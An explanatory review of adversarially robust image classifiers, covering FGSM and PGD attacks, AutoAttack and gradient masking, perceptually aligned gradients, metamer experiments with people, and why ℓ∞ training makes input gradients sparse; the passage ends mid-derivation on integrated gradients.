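# Sparse and human-aligned features in adversarially robust networks, and attempts to give them to standard networks

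## Adversarial training, input gradients and three meanings of transfer

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can make them return a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people barely notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The most widely used remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered in this way. A robust network is one that resists such changes. A standard network has learned only from unaltered pictures.

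*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, cites studies suggesting that people find robust networks easier to understand than standard ones, because their internal representations seem closer to human intuition. Some of the quantities that researchers compute from robust networks are also sparser, meaning more of their entries are zero or nearly zero. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so researchers have looked for other ways to give networks these properties.

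### Representation and input gradient in a small classifier

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Each greyscale image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The first convolutional layer applies 32 small learned filters, and the second applies 64. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every block of four. A layer of 1,024 units combines the results, and the final classifier turns its outputs into ten scores, one per digit.

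The network's representation of the image is the vector of 1,024 activations just before the final classifier. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) use "representation" in the same way for much larger networks.

Training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to lower a measure of error called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) also depends on the image x. With the weights held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel measures how quickly the loss would rise or fall as that pixel became brighter. The 784 derivatives, one per pixel, form the input gradient, ∇ₓL. On an image of a 7, for instance, a large positive entry might mark a spot where extra stroke would start to close the figure into a 9.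 Because the input gradient has one entry per pixel, researchers can display it as a picture and see whether it resembles anything.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An attacker uses the same gradient to find a small change δ that raises the loss. A norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line length of δ.

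Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The common ℓ2 budget is 0.5. An attacker can use it all to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and change every value by only about 2.3 steps. Robust accuracies under the two budgets are therefore not comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) treats the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat.

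Random changes of this size do little harm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise must have very large variance to fool most networks, even though a tiny harmful change exists for virtually any image. Rough arithmetic on the digit network illustrates the difference. Suppose every entry of the input gradient has size 0.01 and each pixel may move by 0.3. If the pixels move up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.3 × 0.01 × √784, or 0.08. If every pixel moves in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up to 0.3 × 0.01 × 784, or 2.35. That would cut the probability of the correct digit from 99% to about 9%, provided the loss stays roughly linear over that distance.

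The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes exactly this move, in one step:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε. After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' digit network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

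A single long step can miss, because the gradient at the starting image describes the loss only nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

In each step, the attacker computes the input gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection Π then enforces the budget ε. For ℓ∞, it moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For ℓ2, it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks that started from a random point within a budget of 8 brightness levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each.

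### From the average loss to the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss over images and labels drawn from a distribution D:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

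In practice, the inner maximisation (the attack) alternates with the outer minimisation (the training). For each batch of images, PGD searches for damaging perturbations against the current weights, and the training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations per batch, which account for most of the compute.

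PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated perturbations with a far higher loss.

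Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the inner attack, and also on the size of the network. With large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. After PGD training, the full-size digit network reached 98.8% accuracy on unperturbed images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, at 87.3% on unperturbed images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

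The first number in each of these pairs is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy, which means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. Robust networks tend to have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks built for the 8/255 budget with standard networks of the same or a related architecture, and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

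### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A successful attack proves that a network fails on an image, but an attack can also miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can greatly overstate it.

How strong an attack can be depends partly on the attacker's access to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's internals and so can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require (Wang, 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*). In a black-box attack, the attacker typically sees only the network's outputs.

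Some defences resist white-box attacks only because their gradients do not help the attacker. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but PGD fails to find them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes several causes. A defence may contain an operation without a usable derivative, add randomness that makes the gradient unreliable, or feed its output back through the network so many times that the gradient explodes or vanishes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as secure against white-box attacks but without a formal proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong warning sign, since a white-box attacker knows more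 about the network and should do at least as well.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, in response to such unreliable testing. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-chosen step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Because the settings are fixed, the inventors of a defence cannot deliberately or accidentally choose weak ones.

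AutoAttack became a standard test largely through RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks. *RobustBench* justifies the choice by a large comparison in which AutoAttack tested almost every defence more strongly than the defence's original publication had. On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The standard network on the same list had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to what they reported in 2017.

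AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of networks with unusual designs. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, therefore generally excludes defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop at test time, and it invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed an operation that suppresses small variations of a network's features around their mean, and reported that it raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaces the operation's gradient with a usable approximation lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operation. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attackers added restarts. Claims that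 sparser features make a network more robust therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

### Three meanings of transfer

"Transfer" has three uses in this literature, and an experiment about one of them may say nothing about the others.

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a network other than the one it was computed for. An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute, attack it and send the result to the target. The success of this attack depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a direct seven-step PGD attack, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained robust copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Resisting examples made for a standard network is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Transferred examples can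 also expose masking. One RobustBench entry, which adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the evaluators included examples computed on the existing network.

In transfer learning, engineers take all or most of a network trained on a large dataset and reuse it for a new task. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze the network and train only a new final classifier on its representations. In full-network fine-tuning, they start from the old weights and continue to train them all. They usually measure success by clean accuracy on the new task, which doesn't show whether the resulting network withstands attack.

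Researchers also speak of transferring a property, such as robustness or input gradients that people can recognise, from one network to another. The receiving network might learn the property from a robust network's outputs, or from training images rebuilt with a robust network's help. A test of this kind of transfer has to measure that property on the receiving network. A network whose gradients look like a robust network's may still fail under PGD, so the appearance of its gradients and its robust accuracy need separate measurements.

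Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) trained networks from scratch with a penalty on their input gradients and used no robust network as a source. Salman and colleagues started from networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then reused their weights on other image tasks and reported accuracy on those tasks. Neither of these well-known papers edits a finished standard network to make it robust, though both can be confused with work that does.

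## What makes the features of robust networks look human-aligned

### Input gradients as pictures

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) visually compared the input gradients of robust and standard networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display, but did not otherwise alter the gradients. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would consider relevant.

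The team then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained the networks with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and attacked them with a budget of 40. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 40 changes every value by about a tenth of its range, which is enough to alter what the picture shows. Attacks on standard networks produced noisy copies of the original, while attacks on robust networks added features of another class, often enough for a person to mistake the subject for a member of that class. Blending the original with the result in varying proportions produced plausible intermediate images. Tsipras and colleagues also took this as evidence against gradient masking, since gradients that can turn one animal into another contain information an attacker can use.

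Adversarial training is only one way to make a network robust. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested another, randomized smoothing. It takes a base network f, adds random noise z to many copies of an image and averages the scores:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

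The averaged scores change slowly as the image changes, and one can use them to compute an ℓ2 distance within which the predicted class provably stays the same. Raising the noise level σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) trained on ImageNet pictures with added noise. At each attack step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture. With an ℓ2 budget of 40, the altered pictures again resembled the target class. At high noise levels the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while at low levels it scattered parts of the object over the picture. Images they generated from a random start often lacked overall coherence, such as a "solar dish" made of several overlapping dishes. The effect therefore does not require adversarial training, although the evidence here consists entirely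 of pictures.

The name "perceptually aligned gradients" comes from this work, and researchers have used it loosely. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that some mean that the gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, while others mean that following the gradient for many steps draws a recognisable object.

### Four tests of the representation

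An input gradient depends on the whole network, including its final classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) examined the representation R(x) just before that classifier in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained under an ℓ2 budget. They worked mainly with Restricted ImageNet and got nearly identical results on the full ImageNet. In each test, they kept the weights fixed and used gradients to change the image.

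**Inversion** rebuilds an image from its representation. The procedure starts from a source image x₁ and searches for a change δ that brings its representation as close as possible to that of a target image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\big\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

Suppose the source shows a dog and the target a bird. With the standard network, the result still looks like the dog, even though its representation is almost the same as the bird's. With the robust network, the result looks like the bird, with the same main features but some different details. The robust network also gave recognisable results for images from classes outside its training data and for structured random patterns.

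Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a limit on the length of δ. On the standard network, a small change to the source was enough to match the target's representation closely, but on the robust network, a close match was possible only when the limit was much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training directly constrains a network only within that budget, so its effect on the representation extends well beyond it.

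**Maximising a coordinate** shows what a single entry of the representation detects. The procedure looks for the change that makes entry i as large as possible:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\, R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

On the standard network, the search easily increases the entry, but the picture often stays close to the starting image or fills with abstract patterns. On the robust network, the search produces a recognisable feature, and the feature is of the same kind for a given entry whether the search starts from different photographs or from noise. The test images that activate the entry most strongly also contain that feature, so it is not merely a product of the search.

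Researchers had obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images. These constraints make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the researcher's idea of a good picture. Engstrom and colleagues used no such constraints for the robust network, and still found its pictures easier to recognise than the constrained ones from a standard VGG-16, another convolutional network.

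**Interpolation** takes weighted averages of two images' representations and inverts each average. With the robust network, this produced a gradual change from one image to the other, whereas averaging the pixels would give two faint, overlapping pictures. A standard network can't produce such a sequence by this method, because its inversions tend to resemble the source whatever the target.

**Adding a feature** builds on coordinate maximisation. The search starts from a photograph and stops as soon as the chosen entry exceeds every other entry, which leaves most of the picture intact. On a robust network, this search added stripes or red limbs to photographs of animals. On a standard network, it raises the entry without adding anything a person would reliably recognise.

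Engstrom and colleagues chose many of the displayed images at random, which lowers the risk that they picked favorable ones, but they still judged the results by eye.

### Tests with human subjects

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used inversion in an experiment with people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. If a network discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should recognise its metamers. The researchers made each metamer by starting from noise and changing it until the activations matched. They kept it only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of images and the network put both images in the same class. Participants then sorted natural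 images and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

For ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from early stages but were close to chance at the latest stages. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise. Two experiments with 20 participants each tested this, one on versions of ResNet-50 and the other on versions of AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers. In both, people recognised the metamers of every robust network significantly more often than those of its standard counterpart. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't help, so exposure to noise doesn't explain the result. A constraint that favoured smooth images made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but by less than adversarial training did.

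Late-stage metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues add that a choice among 16 categories makes the networks look better than they are, because people can pick the right category even for a badly distorted picture. They found a similar pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. Participants in those experiments chose from 793 words, and adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in all but one comparison.

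More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability were correlated across 26 vision networks (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. The first filters out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution, and the second begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the first network much more often. The team concluded that something in adversarial training makes metamers recognisable, and that robustness by itself does not.

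Other networks rarely recognised late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from its robust versions. A standard network therefore seems to ignore some changes that people and other networks notice, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but metamers optimised for several convolutional networks in turn could look natural, whether or not those networks were robust.

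Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, also rebuilt images from noise, mostly using the representation before the final classifier, but they asked people an easier question. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each rebuilt image looked more like the target photograph or the noise it had started from. Each survey covered 100 images and had three participants. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of the target.

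| Dataset and network | Robust version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 0.0% |

The standard networks score near zero rather than 50% because their rebuilt images still look like the noise. In another task, people matched each rebuilt image to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. They were right 99.5% of the time for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and 38.4% for the standard one. When the three photographs resembled one another, they were still right 97.1% of the time for the robust network.

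These scores look much better than the metamer results, but the tasks differ. A blurry shape with the right colours is clearly closer to the photograph than to noise, yet a person may not be able to name what it shows. Nanda and colleagues found that architecture affects the scores. The robust VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 scored only 38.8%, although its robust accuracy was less than five percentage points below the best in the group. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that robustness alone does not determine how human-like a network's invariances are.

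The choice of rebuilt image affects the result even more. Many images can share nearly the same representation, and plain gradient descent finds only some of them. Nanda and colleagues therefore added a term to the search that favors images that look different from the target. They scored the results with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people, because surveys on every network would have cost too much. With this term, the score of the robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 63% to 0.3%, and that of the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 from 51% to 14%. Robust networks also treat some very different-looking images as nearly the same. The surveys used only images from the plain search.

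How human-aligned a standard network's features appear also depends on the method used to search for images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to find images that differ greatly from an original in pixel values but that a network represents similarly. For late layers of a standard network, other networks classified these images much more accurately than the same network's metamers. Part of the gap between robust and standard networks in metamer tests may therefore come from how researchers generate the images. The paper also applied its method to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Engstrom and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results do not show that adversarial training has the same effect on transformers.

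The surveys and metamer tests support the claim that robust representations as a whole retain more of what people recognise. But participants in these experiments were not asked to interpret single entries of a representation, so the results do not directly test the claim that one entry detects stripes and another detects red limbs.

### Why robustness might favour recognisable features

Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation based on which features survive an attack. In their mathematical example, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way can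 therefore gain accuracy by using the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the accuracy of the average to about 0.1%. The strong feature has size 1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and it remains 95% accurate. Adversarial training in this example leads to a classifier that relies on the strong feature, giving up some clean accuracy to reach 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. In photographs, the weak features might be faint pixel patterns that people never notice, while an object's outline would be more like the strong feature. The example shows how robustness can change which features a network uses, but not that strong features are always the ones people use.

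The same authors also argue that a network that ignores changes within the usual perturbation budgets shares an invariance with people, who don't react to those changes either. Feather and colleagues point out that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore some changes that people ignore, but doesn't guarantee that people ignore every change the network ignores. Metamers test for the latter, so a robust network can still have metamers that people can't recognise.

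Srinivas and colleagues propose a more geometric account of input gradients. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, so natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. They treat this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Small steps along the surface from any natural image lead to other plausible images, while steps at right angles to it lead to implausible ones. The gradient of a network's output f splits into an on-manifold part, which lies along the surface, and an off-manifold part, which is at right angles to it.

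Let u be a small random perturbation with variance σ² in every direction. It changes the output by about ∇f · u, so the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold part of u is applied, the average is σ²‖∇ᵒᶠᶠf‖². Dividing one by the other gives, for very small σ,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

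The left side measures how sensitive the network is to off-manifold noise relative to noise in general. The right side measures how much of the gradient points off the manifold. A network that barely reacts to implausible changes therefore has gradients that point towards plausible images. The result holds for larger perturbations only if the surface is fairly flat.

A gradient that lies on the manifold can still highlight irrelevant pixels, because a change to the lawn behind a cat can also be plausible. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given full knowledge of the data, lie entirely in the signal. They hypothesise that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they lie in the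 signal. Such gradients would be zero on the background and therefore sparse.

It remains to explain why robust training would favour off-manifold robustness, since neither PGD nor random noise distinguishes between the two kinds of direction. Srinivas and colleagues answer with a simpler form of robust training, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the gradient:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

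A classifier must react to some changes along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, so the ordinary loss works against the on-manifold penalty. Nothing works against the off-manifold penalty, because the training images lie on the manifold. Training can therefore reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient without raising the ordinary loss much.

To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at several strengths. They used a separate network to estimate the manifold, then measured how much each trained network's output changed under noise along the manifold (on-manifold) and perpendicular to it (off-manifold). With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. As the training strength increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity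 to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

The researchers also used LPIPS to compare the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns how to make a noisy picture more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. This pattern might help explain why Feather and colleagues found no clear relation between how robust a network was and how recognisable its metamers were, although the two studies measured different things.

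The team also tested the networks on MNIST digits with the letter "A" added as a distractor. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. This is good evidence that robust training shifts sensitivity towards the signal, at least when signal and distractor occupy separate pixels.

This account has gaps, some of which Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. They do not prove that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and they use the diffusion model as a stand-in for the best possible classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute. An automatic comparison with a diffusion model is also different from asking people what they see. Where an image has no distractor, even the best classifier's gradients may highlight almost everything. Srinivas and colleagues give ordinary MNIST as an example,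 along with datasets that have many varied classes, where the background often helps identify the class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reports that training a network towards aligned gradients makes it more robust, so the relation between gradients and robustness may also run in the opposite direction.

### Colour bias

A feature such as average colour can survive small perturbations and still be a poor guide to what a picture shows. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift the average of one colour channel by at most about 4 of the 255 brightness steps. A network that associates blue with ships or aeroplanes can therefore keep using that association after adversarial training.

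Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested for such a bias in two ways. They replaced every pixel of a test image with the image's average colour, which removes all shape and texture, and measured how often networks still chose the right class. They also put a red, green, blue or white border around otherwise unchanged images and measured the loss of accuracy. The borders were 1 to 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 20 on ImageNet.

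In experiments, robust networks relied on colour, and adding a border to an image could severely reduce their accuracy even though a person would still recognise the object. Thin borders are the fairer test because a one-pixel border covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, while a four-pixel border covers 44% and may hide part of the object.

Even a one-pixel white border changes a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 9.6, far more than the largest training budget in the experiments, which was 4. The network's failure therefore doesn't contradict its measured robustness. People can ignore a border because they recognise it as separate from the object, but training against small pixel changes gives a network no examples from which to learn that.

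## Why adversarial training makes input gradients sparse

A robust network's input gradients are often sparser than a standard network's, so fewer pixels stand out when researchers display them as pictures. The adversarial training objective contains only the loss on perturbed images, with no explicit term for sparsity. The sparsity comes from the way an attacker uses the gradient, and it depends on the norm that limits the attack.

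### From the worst perturbation to a gradient penalty

When the perturbation δ is small, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The last term multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step gives the largest increase, and each pixel adds ε times the absolute value of its gradient entry. The total is ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of those absolute values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker does best by moving a distance ε straight along the gradient, which adds ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. The general rule for a gradient g is

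$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \delta\cdot g \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm in the budget. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Adversarial training therefore solves approximately the same problem as ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_*\,\big]$$

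One can also add a gradient penalty to ordinary training directly, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) derives the ℓ∞ case and bounds the error of the linear approximation. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of ℓ2 distance, the error for a perturbation of ℓ2 length r is at most λr²/2. The common CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7, so at that budget the approximation is reliable only if the gradient changes slowly around the image.

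Unlike an ℓ2 penalty, an ℓ1 penalty favours zeros. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of about 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can raise the loss equally with either. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42, so an ℓ∞ attacker can raise the loss about 42% more with the gradient that is spread over both entries.

Shrinking one entry of the gradient by a small amount lowers the ℓ1 norm by that same amount, however small the entry already is. The same change lowers the ℓ2 norm in proportion to the entry's size relative to the norm, so the effect fades as the entry approaches zero. An ℓ1 penalty therefore keeps pushing small entries to zero, while an ℓ2 penalty mostly shrinks the large ones.

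Training changes the weights and cannot set gradient entries one by one, so the penalty makes zeros more likely without guaranteeing them.

### Strong and weak features in a one-layer network

No approximation is necessary for a network with a single layer. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) analysed a classifier that computes ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the input features xᵢ weighted by wᵢ, and predicts the label y = +1 or −1 from its sign. The loss has the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where g is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression, with g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is an example.

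The worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts each feature by ε in the direction −y·sgn(wᵢ). This lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by ε|wᵢ| for every feature, so the loss under attack is exactly

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, picks a random example and moves each weight against the derivative of this loss. With a learning rate of 1, the move is

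$$\Delta w_i = g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

The yxᵢ term moves the weight towards agreement with the label. The ε term pulls the weight towards zero, and for a given slope g′ the pull is equally strong on small and large weights.

The theorem of Chalasani and colleagues describes the average of this move over the data. They first shift each feature so that its mean is aᵢ in the class +1 and −aᵢ in the class −1. The number aᵢ, which equals the average of yxᵢ, is the feature's strength. The theorem also assumes that, once the label is known, the feature is independent of the others. Write ḡ′ for the average slope of the loss under attack. If wᵢ = 0, the average move is ḡ′aᵢ. Otherwise,

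$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\overline{\Delta w_i} \;\le\; \overline{g'}\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big)$$

and the two sides become equal as wᵢ approaches zero. A negative left side means that the weight shrinks. The full theorem covers groups of features that may depend on one another, as long as the group is independent of the rest given the label. It replaces the strength with a weighted average over the group.

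Suppose a strong feature has strength 0.5 and a weak one has strength 0.05. Training has just begun, and both weights are slightly positive. With all weights near zero, the slope of the logistic loss is about 1/2. The average moves are then as follows:

| Training | Strong feature (0.5) | Weak feature (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 0 | +0.25 | +0.025 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.025 |

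Ordinary training increases both weights. Adversarial training slightly slows the growth of the strong weight and makes the weak one shrink. Because the inequality gives an upper limit, the weak weight shrinks on average whenever it is positive. If it reaches exactly zero, the next step raises it slightly and the following step lowers it again, so it stays close to zero. For the strong feature, the inequality guarantees growth only while the weight is small.

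The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example meet the condition for shrinking, because their strength of 0.03 is below the budget of 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues' argument was about the final classifier that adversarial training should produce, whereas the theorem describes how single training steps lead towards it. The theorem does not identify the final weights, which Chalasani and colleagues considered much harder to analyse. The effects should be strongest early in training, when the network still makes many errors and the average slope is large. The version of the theorem for more than two classes needs further assumptions about the data.

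### From weights to explanations

An attribution method scores each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. Integrated gradients, the method in the theory of Chalasani and colleagues, starts from a baseline input u, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient of the output F along the way and multiplies each entry by the total change in that feature. The scores add up to F(x) − F(u). For a one-layer network, they have a simple form:

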